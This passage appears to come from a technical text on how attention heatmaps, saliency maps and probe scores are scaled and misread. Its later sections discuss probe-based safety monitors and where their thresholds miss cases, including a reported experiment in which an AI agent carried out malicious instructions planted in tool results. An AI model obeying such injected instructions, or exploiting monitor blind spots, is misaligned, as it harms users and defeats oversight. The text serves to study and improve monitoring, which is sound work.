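Training can also concentrate attention when the task does not require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) showed mathematically in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that training a simplified attention model pushes softmax weights toward a single token even when an even spread would work equally well. They also trained a small transformer to classify texts whose category could be identified from any single word. Changing one word could easily flip the prediction of a model with one layer and one head, though the effect faded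 as they added more layers and heads. In the smallest model, the dark cell in an attention heatmap therefore marked a word that strongly affected the output but was no more informative than the words around it.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about what attention heatmaps explain before most of this was known. They mainly studied recurrent networks (models that read a text word by word) with an attention layer near the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

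To test whether attention agrees with other measures of a word's importance, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word) and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. On movie reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, and between attention and deletion about 0.30. On a set of newsgroup posts, both were below 0.15. They cautioned that neither gradients nor deletion is a ground truth for importance, and that many irrelevant words could lower the correlation. But gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

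This part of Jain and Wallace's case has held up best, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted it in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). The agreement was probably poor because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into the vector at each position, so a weight on a word's position is not a weight on the word alone. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler model that processes each word separately before attention, the correlation with gradients on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. Transformers mix information across positions in every layer, so the same caution applies to them.

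The premise about different weights was more controversial. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights of trained models, or searched for very different ones, and often got nearly the same prediction. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. In some cases, such as when a model detected diabetes in a hospital record, changing the weights usually did change the prediction.

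Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that these alternative weights did not come from a working model. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately. Reviews averaged 179 tokens and only one output number had to stay the same, so it was easy to find weights that preserved it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. They found that whole models can be trained to make nearly the same predictions with different attention weights, although the differences were less extreme. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training models this way failed to produce different weights on question answering and inference tasks.

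Two other tests by Wiegreffe and Pinter help show when the weights carry information. In the first, they gave every word the same weight. The model did almost as well as before on two news datasets, so its learned weights could not have explained much there. In the second, they used the learned weights to guide a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. The table gives the simple model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

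| Task | Equal weights | Weights learned by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 |
| Type of anemia | 0.873 | 0.931 |
| Sentiment of sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 |

The learned weights helped on all four tasks, so they were not arbitrary. They are useful evidence about which words tend to matter, but they do not prove that the original model made a particular decision because of the highlighted words.

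Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested that link more directly. They set individual weights to zero, rescaled the rest to total one, and checked whether the model's classification changed. Removing the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed the classification in models that attended to whole sentences. Serrano and Smith noted that the top sentence may still have been relevant, since several sentences may have pointed to the same category.

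Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another until the model's classification changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the highest weights first should change the classification quickly. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before attention, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

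Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. An overseer deciding whether to stop a model needs a faithful one. The 2019 experiments also examined only one attention layer at a time. Current models have dozens of layers with many heads in each, so a heatmap of one head shows a tiny part of the computation.

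### Saturated weights and gradient estimates

Gradients did better than attention weights in those tests, but softmax can make gradients fail badly. Researchers use gradients because patching requires a separate run for every component, while one gradient calculation covers all components. They estimate a patch's effect by multiplying the gradient of the output by the size of the change the patch would make. This estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant over that change.

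Like an output probability, an attention weight α changes at a rate of α × (1 − α) per unit of its own score, so a change in the score barely moves the weight when it is close to 0 or 1. A weight in either range is called saturated.

Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 10 and 0, so the first has a weight of 99.995%. A patch would lower the first token's score to −10. The slope of the weight at the starting score is about 0.000045, and multiplying it by the change of 20 gives an estimated drop of 0.0009. The actual drop is 0.9999, about 1,100 times as large. A display of gradient estimates would show the component that set this score as negligible, but patching it would redirect almost all of the head's attention. The estimate can also be too large. If both scores start at 0, raising one by 10 gives an estimated increase in weight of 2.5, although the weight can rise by at most 0.5.

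Sinks probably make saturation common. A head with nearly all its weight on the first token is in the flat region, so gradients will tend to miss the components that keep it inactive. For example, a patch might activate the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B even though the gradient did not predict it. Researchers can reduce the error by recalculating the softmax exactly with the patched scores and using gradients only for the later steps. They can then check the most important results with actual patches.

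### Models whose weights need not add up to one

Developers can also change the attention mechanism itself. Su and colleagues find that research since 2025 has turned toward designs that prevent sinks, such as modified softmax functions, learned biases and gates that scale attention depending on the input.

One modification adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. The four tokens that each scored −8 would then get weights of 0.03% instead of 25%, and a heatmap could show that no token was a strong match. But when Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, its perplexity still rose from 18 to more than 29,000 without the opening tokens. Sigmoid attention has worked better. In models with a billion parameters, Gu and colleagues found sinks in 2.5% of heads with sigmoid attention, compared with 45% with softmax, and the sigmoid model was only slightly worse at predicting text.

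Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid values by their total to compare sigmoid models with softmax models. That is reasonable for counting sinks, but a heatmap that did the same would again make an inactive head look active. In a gated model, a head can have a dark cell and a long value vector and still contribute almost nothing if its gate is nearly closed, so a display would need to multiply the weight by both the vector's length and the gate's value.

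## What rescaling does to a saliency map

A saliency map colors each part of an input by its estimated importance to the output. The simplest kind shows gradients, which researchers can calculate for almost any neural network, whereas only some models have attention weights. Most research on these maps concerns image classifiers, though the same methods can color the words of a sentence. Before displaying a map, software usually removes the values' signs, merges the color channels, caps the largest values and rescales the rest. The map then shows where the large values are, but not how large they are.

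### From gradient to attribution

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the basic method, which takes the gradient of the predicted class's score, usually its logit, with respect to every input pixel. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the method produces 150,528 gradients.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose a model's score is 2a + 0.1b, and in one image a is 0 and b is 1. The gradients are 2 and 0.1, so the map highlights a, although the whole score comes from b. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 0.1, which are the actual contributions. But this method can never highlight a black pixel, which is stored as 0, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

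Integrated gradients extends this idea to networks whose gradients change with the input. It moves in small steps from a baseline image, usually all black, to the real one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change. The results, called attributions, add up to the model's score for the image minus its score for the baseline. If the score is a logit, each attribution is therefore in logits, a unit an overseer could use.

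Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of on pixels. It weights each channel in that layer by the average gradient of the class score across the channel. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative results to zero, which removes evidence against the class before any scaling.

These methods usually explain the score of one class at a time. Fur in a photograph may raise the logits for "husky" and "Shih Tzu" by the same amount. The map for "husky" would highlight the fur, even though the fur does not make the model prefer either breed. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that users often want this kind of comparison between classes, and that most saliency methods do not provide it.

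### The steps before display

In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019), Singla, Wallace and colleagues turned attributions into a picture by taking absolute values, adding up the three color channels, capping the results at the 99th percentile, and dividing so that every value lay between 0 and 1. Many tools also smooth or enlarge the map and lay it over the photograph.

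| Step | What it discards |
|---|---|
| Take absolute values | Whether a pixel raised or lowered the score |
| Add up the color channels | Which color mattered |
| Cap at the 99th percentile | Differences among the top 1% of pixels |
| Divide to reach the range 0 to 1 | The original size and unit |
| Smooth or enlarge | Fine detail, or the true coarseness of the measurement |
| Overlay on the photograph | The fixed link between a color and a value |

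A pixel with gradients of +0.4, −0.4 and 0 in its three channels gets a total of 0.8 if the software takes absolute values before adding, and 0 if it keeps the signs. The way of merging channels can also change which pixel ranks first. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that keeps only the largest absolute value of the three. If one pixel has gradients of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 and another has 0.6, 0 and 0, adding ranks the first pixel higher (0.9 to 0.6), while taking the largest ranks the second higher (0.6 to 0.3).

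Capping a saliency map at the 99th percentile displays the top 1% of pixels at full strength, whatever their differences. In a map of 50,176 pixels, that is about 500. If the 99th percentile is 0.02 and the largest value is 0.8, pixels with those two values look identical, although one value is 40 times the other. Designers have good reason to use the cap, because dividing by the largest value instead would put 99% of these pixels in the lowest 2.5% of the color scale and leave the picture almost blank. But the cap also puts about 500 pixels at full strength in a map of pure noise.

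Suppose the largest attribution is 0.8 logits in one image and 0.008 in another, and the tool divides each map by its own maximum. Both maximums become 1, so both pixels appear in the same dark red. If the attributions are accurate, the first pixel accounts for a hundred times as much of the score as the second, but a reader comparing the two maps cannot tell. Singla and colleagues proved that two of their methods give nearly proportional results when a model is confident and has many classes. They treated the two methods as equivalent because multiplying a map by a constant does not change the picture. That is reasonable for finding the important places within one image, but not for comparing images.

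A Grad-CAM map has only the resolution of the layer it comes from. If that layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. To enlarge the map, the software interpolates between 49 values to fill 50,176 pixels. This produces smooth slopes that may seem to follow the outline of an object, although the map has only one value for each cell and can't distinguish between parts of it.

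When software blends a saliency map with the photograph, the color on the screen depends on both, so the same attribution looks different over snow and over a dark coat. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) normalized its maps and laid them over the input in rainbow colors, from dark blue for unimportant areas to red for important ones. The paper acknowledges that rainbow scales are controversial but uses them because they are the norm for saliency maps.

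### Where zero falls on the color scale

Some tools show positive and negative attributions in different colors. The reader then needs to know which color means zero, which depends on the software's settings. *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for Zennit, a toolkit that computes and draws attributions, describes two kinds of color map. Signed maps run from blue through white to red, with white as the neutral color, while unsigned maps run from white to red.

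Zennit also offers two ways of fitting values to either color map. One is min-max rescaling. The other, the symmetric option, finds the largest absolute value m and stretches the range from −m to m, so that zero always lands in the middle. The documentation demonstrates both on a pattern with values from −0.5 to 1. The formulas give the following colors:

| Color map and scaling | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
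|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, min-max | Full blue | Light blue | White | Full red |
| Signed, symmetric | Half-strength blue | White | Faint red | Full red |
| Unsigned, min-max | White | Light red | Medium red | Full red |
| Unsigned, min-max after absolute values | Medium red | White | Faint red | Full red |

In the first row, zero is light blue and every positive value below 0.25 is also blue. A reader who takes blue to mean "counts against this class" would get the direction wrong for all of those positive values. Zennit's developers warn that combining a signed color map with min-max scaling creates "the illusion of a shifted center" and makes the attributions look mostly negative. They recommend symmetric scaling for signed values. Yet both settings are the toolkit's defaults, so a user who changes nothing gets the result in the first row.

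### Maps from networks with random weights

These steps can turn almost any numbers into a plausible picture, so researchers wanted a test that did not depend on how convincing a map looks. The workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back to the input, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. A random network has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change. Random networks instead produced maps similar to those of trained ones, both to the eye and by rank correlation.

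In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that two choices in the analysis had produced this result for integrated gradients, a method they had helped to develop. They examined a network that classifies MNIST images, which show handwritten digits in white on black. The two choices were to compare absolute values and to include the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives these pixels an attribution of exactly zero for any network, trained or random. The shared zeros raise the rank correlation even between unrelated maps. If zeros replace the same half of the entries in two lists of random positive numbers, the lists' rank correlation is already above 0.8.

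When the black pixels were left out, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Chance would give roughly the same correlation, because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's brightness, which is the same in both maps. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. In the pictures, parts of a digit "8" flipped from positive to negative as the weights were randomized, which a display of absolute values would have hidden.

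Sundararajan and Taly also noticed that the sum of the attributions fell toward zero as more of the network became random, but the software stretched every map to the full range of brightness. A map whose attributions accounted for almost none of the score therefore looked as strong as the original. Their reply covers one method and one dataset, and they state that they were not trying to show that such maps are trustworthy.

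Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published the full version of the study later that year as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reported rank correlations with and without absolute values, and tested a large image classifier as well as small networks trained on digits and clothing.

| Method | Effect of making the weights random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | The map changes | Pass |
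| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Fail |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The signs change, but the picture still looks similar | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero at each layer of the backward pass, which makes the picture cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that picture by a Grad-CAM map. For integrated gradients, the correlation without absolute values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, as Sundararajan and Taly had found. With absolute values, it stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in one example after several blocks of the network were random.

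In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit as positive evidence. The integrated gradients maps kept the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

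This is partly because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images at the time, respond to edges even before training. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3-pixel filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter positions gave positive results. In a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

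The objection about signs therefore explains the result for integrated gradients but not the one for guided backpropagation. It also does not help someone who sees only absolute values, since that person cannot tell a trained network from a random one. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to the range −1 to 1 and conceded that this hides the link between the sum of the attributions and the model's score. They argued that such a property usually cannot be visualized and would not affect how people see the map. However, Sundararajan and Taly had shown the sum by printing it under each picture.

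Later studies found that whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images built to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different from the maps of a random network. Such a difference is hard to see in a photograph with a single object in the middle, because a map that follows the model and a map that follows the edges both highlight the object.

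### How normalization affects the checks

Researchers have to put two maps on the same scale before measuring how similar they are, so the checks also have a normalization problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that scaling a map for the human eye differs from scaling it for comparison. People viewing a map need a limited range with visible differences in color, while comparing maps requires a divisor that stays stable from map to map. The maximum is a poor choice of divisor because it depends on a single pixel.

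Binder's team instead divided by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. Suppose one pixel in a map of 50,176 has the value 10 and all the others have the value 1. If that pixel rises to 20, dividing by the maximum halves every other scaled value, from 0.1 to 0.05, while dividing by the root mean square lowers them by only 0.3%. The team also preferred the root mean square to the standard deviation, which measures distance from the average, because zero means "no contribution" in an attribution map and the average has no such meaning.

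Even with better scaling, the check does not compare methods fairly. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of random noise get nearly the best possible score, because noise from one network never resembles noise from another. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass. Faithful maps, meanwhile, may stay similar because the network's behavior has not fully changed. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, randomizing later layers cannot make the lake affect the output. In a network with shortcuts around its layers, the logits stayed correlated after one layer was randomized, so an accurate map should not have changed completely either. The researchers concluded that the check can show whether random weights affect a method's maps at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

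In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) also criticized min-max scaling in the original test, because the smallest and largest values vary almost arbitrarily from one method to another. One of the two replacements they proposed averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them. This made gradient-based methods look worse, as Binder's argument predicts. But the gap between the best and worst methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so the noise that averaging removed explains only a small part of the gap.

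The other replacement sorts a map's values into bins, measures how evenly they spread over the bins, and checks whether the spread increases when the whole network is made random, rather than comparing maps pixel by pixel. It keeps the values' signs and needs no separate normalization. Across ten methods and four combinations of network and dataset, Hedström and colleagues found no method consistently best, and they concluded that all ten performed poorly in absolute terms.

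### Deleting and restoring the highlighted pixels

Randomizing the weights tests whether a map depends on the model, but an overseer usually wants to know whether the highlighted region affected this output. Deletion and insertion tests check this by changing the image. In a deletion test, software removes pixels from most to least important and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map ranks pixels well, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so the probability should rise quickly.

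The score is the area under the resulting curve of class probability against the share of pixels deleted. Suppose a model gives a class a probability of 0.90. Deleting 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels in the order set by one map lowers the probability to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.23. With a second map, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 and 0, and the area is about 0.54. The first map's lower score means that its order removes the pixels that matter sooner.

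These tests use only the order of the pixels. Multiplying a map by 100, or dividing it by its own maximum, leaves the score unchanged, so a map can get a perfect score in a deletion test and still show a trivial value in dark red. The tests also reveal little about the order of the highest-ranked pixels. Elisha and colleagues deleted pixels in steps of 10%, which is about 5,000 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, so the first step would remove all 500 pixels at the cap, whatever their order. Taking absolute values does affect the score, because pixels that counted against the class may then rank near the top, and deleting those raises the probability of the class.

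Elisha's team measured probabilities instead of logits because probabilities have fixed limits and are easier to interpret. But a softmax probability near 100% barely changes when the logits change. If two regions each contribute 5 to a logit difference of 10, deleting the first barely lowers the probability, and then deleting the second lowers it to 50%, so the second appears to have contributed nearly everything.

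The main objection is that a photograph with pixels missing is unlike any image the model saw in training, as Rebuffi and colleagues note. The probability may fall because the model reacts to the shape of the black patch rather than because it has lost information. Deleting random regions of the same size is a control for this. If deleting the highlighted region lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, but deleting random regions lowers it to 0.5 on average, most of the drop would come from deleting any region of that size.

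Researchers have tried to make the changed images less strange. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with patches from a blurred copy of the same photograph, which removes texture but keeps the colors. Elisha and colleagues used black pixels by default and found the same trends with blur and random noise. Their comparisons are therefore less likely to depend on one particular filling, though all of these fillings produce unnatural images.

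Retraining is another way to avoid the problem. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test in which researchers remove the pixels a saliency map ranks highest from the training images, then train new classifiers on what is left. If the map found the important pixels, the new classifiers should be much less accurate. The damage is not unusual to these classifiers because they were trained on damaged images, but they are also different models from the original. If the original recognized dogs by their faces, a new classifier might learn to recognize them by their legs and stay accurate. A map that correctly highlighted the faces would then fail the test.

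Deletion tests and random-weight tests can disagree. When Binder's team ran their deletion test, which uses blurring, on 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, although it had failed the random-weight sanity checks. Both results can be correct. Removing an object's outlines probably hurts any classifier, so a method that mostly finds outlines can do well in a deletion test without revealing much about what a particular model learned. An overseer who wants to know whether a model has learned to rely on the wrong features needs a method that passes both kinds of test.

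### One scale per image or a shared scale

Scaling each saliency map to its own maximum makes small attributions visible. On a shared scale from 0 to 0.8, a map whose largest attribution is 0.008 would use only the lowest 1% of the colors and look blank. Scaled to its own maximum, the same map shows where its largest attributions are, and a reader can compare places within it because dividing by the maximum preserves ratios. This helps a developer who already knows that the model called an X-ray abnormal and wants to know which part of the picture to check. But it doesn't help an overseer search a hundred images for the few in which a hospital's watermark affected the diagnosis, because the watermark could be dark red in all of them.

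Some recent systems share a scale across part of their data. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which looks for signs of depression in videos of people's faces, scales each clip as a whole. It fits 98% of the clip's attributions to the range 0 to 1 and leaves 2% outside it. A viewer can therefore compare moments within a clip, but not one patient's clip with another's.

*CHiQPM* (2025), which presents an image classifier with interpretable features, takes its reference value from the training data. It notes that an earlier method drew each feature's map in the full range of colors, however active the feature was. CHiQPM instead divides the feature's activation by its average across the training images where it was active, caps the result at 1, and multiplies the map by it. If a feature averages 2.0 when active and reaches only 0.2 in a new image, its map appears at 10% of full strength. A viewer can therefore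 recognize a weak activation from a single image, but because of the cap, a feature at twice its average looks the same as one at its average.

General tools such as Zennit can do something similar. Zennit lets users set the lowest and highest values of the color scale, and using the same values for a whole set of images gives them a shared scale. The range then has to appear next to the picture, because a nearly white map could mean either that no pixel mattered or that the range was too wide. A designer can also keep a separate scale for each image and print the magnitudes that the scaling removed. With a caption such as "darkest red = 0.008 logits, total for the image = 6 logits", a reader could see the faint structure and still know that it is faint.

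Saliency maps can share a color scale only if their attributions are in the same unit. A gradient is a rate of change and an integrated gradient is an amount, so 0.5 on a gradient map has no fixed relation to 0.5 on an integrated gradients map.

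## What a probe score of 0.95 refers to

A probe tests a model's activations for one chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful, and produces a number between 0 and 1. People readily take a score of 0.95 to mean a 95% chance that the property is present. Whether they are right depends on how the developers trained the probe, which examples they used, and how common the property is in the inputs the probe runs on.

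### How the length of the weights sets the percentage

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through the logistic function:

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

Here a₁ to a_d are the numbers in the activation, w₁ to w_d are the weights, b is the constant, and p is the score on the screen. The second line is the two-option softmax with s in place of the logit difference, so p also flattens near 0 and 1.

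The direction of the weight vector determines which cases score higher than others, and its length determines how quickly p approaches 0 or 1. If s is 1.5, the screen shows 0.82. Doubling all the weights and the constant raises s to 3 and the displayed score to 0.95.

| s | p, original weights | p, weights halved | p, weights doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
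| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

All three versions rank the cases in the same order and put the same ones above 0.5. A score of 95% would alarm an overseer more than one of 82%, although both reflect the same information in the activation.

Developers control the length of the weight vector mainly through regularization, a penalty on large weights during training. Activations contain thousands of numbers, so some direction often separates the training examples perfectly. Lengthening the weight vector along that direction then always reduces the training loss, because it pushes every example's score closer to 0 or 1. The weights keep growing until the penalty or the end of training stops them. A stronger penalty gives less extreme scores, but it also changes the direction slightly and can change how the examples rank.

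Researchers usually choose the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out examples, as Miao and Ungar (2026) did for the probes in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. If "best" means the best ranking, this procedure does not favor accurate percentages.

Some probes also normalize the activation first. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) takes each number in the activation, subtracts its average over the training examples and divides by its standard deviation. The scores therefore depend on how a case compares with the training set, and the same activation would score differently if the training set had a different average.

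### Why a good ranking does not imply calibration

Researchers usually rate probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a probe gives every harmful request 0.95 and every harmless one 0.90, its AUROC is 1, yet it rates each harmless request as 90% likely to be harmful. Checking calibration requires comparing the scores with observed frequencies, as researchers do for output probabilities.

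A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Suppose that out of 100 harmless cases, 8 score 0.9 and 92 score 0.1, while every harmful case scores 0.5. The AUROC is 0.92. But if an operator can tolerate false alarms on at most 5% of harmless cases, the threshold has to be above 0.9, and the probe misses every harmful case.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent read tool results containing malicious instructions, and a probe on its activations predicted whether it would carry them out. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced rates of 19% to 20%. Gao labels this evidence insufficient because the experiment fell short of the 40 positive cases required in advance.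 On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 but caught only 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting.

Part of the gap in the agent experiment arises because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts but applied the false-alarm limit to whole cases of ten attempts. One alarm on a safe attempt counted against the limit. If its errors are independent, a probe that wrongly flags 5% of safe attempts will flag 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of cases with ten safe attempts. An overseer who sees a false-alarm rate therefore needs to know whether it refers to tokens, messages or whole conversations.

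### When the property is rare

Suppose a probe catches 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. Of the 1,098 alarms, only 99, or 9%, are true.

Catching every harmful prompt would raise the share of flagged prompts that are harmful to only 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, which is why developers of monitors concentrate on false alarms.

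What a score means also depends on the balance of harmful and harmless passages in training. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a paper from the AI developer Reflection AI, describes a probe trained with equal weight on the two. Suppose a probe trained this way is perfectly calibrated for an even mix. A score of 0.95 then means the odds of harm are 19 to 1. Since the starting odds were even, the activation has multiplied them by 19. Where one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the same activation gives odds of 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%.

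A developer who knows how common the property is can correct for this by subtracting the logarithm of 999, about 6.9, from s. This works if the harmful and harmless prompts otherwise resemble those in training. Without the correction, the screen shows 95% for a case that is almost certainly harmless.

### How laboratories set thresholds

Developers of deployed probes mostly avoid interpreting the score. They choose a threshold by counting how many cases it would flag in sample data, so the length of the weight vector doesn't affect which cases are flagged.

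Anthropic sets thresholds according to the share of conversations it is willing to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares probes and other classifiers at thresholds that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The full system uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a one-month trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and the system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred of the probe's alarms led to a flag. A first-stage alarm is weak evidence by design, because a false alarm only leads to some extra computation.

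For those exchanges, Anthropic's system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's. Doubling the probe's weights would therefore double its influence on the combined score, even though the probe alone would still rank exchanges in the same order.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's developers chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The threshold therefore reflects a judgment that disturbing ordinary users is ten times as bad as missing an attack, and nobody could infer that judgment from the number itself.

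Reflection AI set thresholds for whole conversations so that its probe flagged at most 1% or 5% of the harmless ones in its validation data, then kept those thresholds fixed on new data. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless test conversations, 5.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions. The false-alarm rate varied nearly tenfold with the kind of traffic.

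A threshold can also be unreliable because it was set from too few examples. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested probes on models that control robots. Each threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate was set from 40 to 47 harmless instructions, so it was in effect the highest score among them. One threshold was 0.0009, and the probe flagged six of ten harmless instructions for a new task. A screen showing whole percentages would have displayed 0% for some scores high enough to raise an alarm.

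Gao gives the smallest number of harmless examples needed to set a threshold. The chance that m harmless examples all miss the top 5% of scores is 0.95 to the power m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. With fewer examples, nobody can be 95% confident that even a threshold set at the highest observed score keeps the false alarm rate under 5%. By the same calculation, a 1% limit requires 299 examples.

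### Floors and ceilings

Even a correctly measured probe score can be hard to interpret, because the answer may be obvious from the input alone. A probe that detects from a model's activations that a text is in French shows little about the model if a list of common French words would work as well. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a normalization to address this.

Garg mostly uses R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The floor is the best R² that anyone could achieve from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the whole input. The difference between them is the headroom. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

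U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and how noisy it is. The true effect also varies between studies by an amount the model is not given, called the heterogeneity. To weight the studies correctly, the model must infer the heterogeneity from how much the estimates disagree. Garg used a probe to try to read the logarithm of the total weight from the activations. The floor was what the reported noise levels alone could predict, and the ceiling was what the noise levels and estimates could predict together. Garg then switched to noisier studies.

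| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Raw R² of the probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The raw score suggests that the model's internal representation got worse, but the normalized score suggests that the noisier data contained less information about the heterogeneity and that the activations still captured about the same share of that information.

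Headroom shrank here because the input contained less information about the hidden quantity, which lowered the ceiling. It can also shrink because the floor rises, which happens when the target no longer depends much on the hidden quantity and simple information is enough to predict it.

A model's share of headroom can stay stable even when the model no longer performs well. On the original data, the models' error was within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows the heterogeneity. On the noisier data, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times as large.

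Garg also re-analyzed four well-known studies of language models. Garg computed the floors from the input alone, without any language model, for example by counting short letter sequences in place names. Garg set the ceiling to 1 because nobody could estimate it for most of these tasks. The scores are R² for places and accuracy for everything else.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
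|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide (Llama-2-70B) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in the US (Llama-2-70B) | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Location of places in New York City (Llama-2-70B) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| The same (Llama-2-7B) | 0.33 | 0.22 | −17% |
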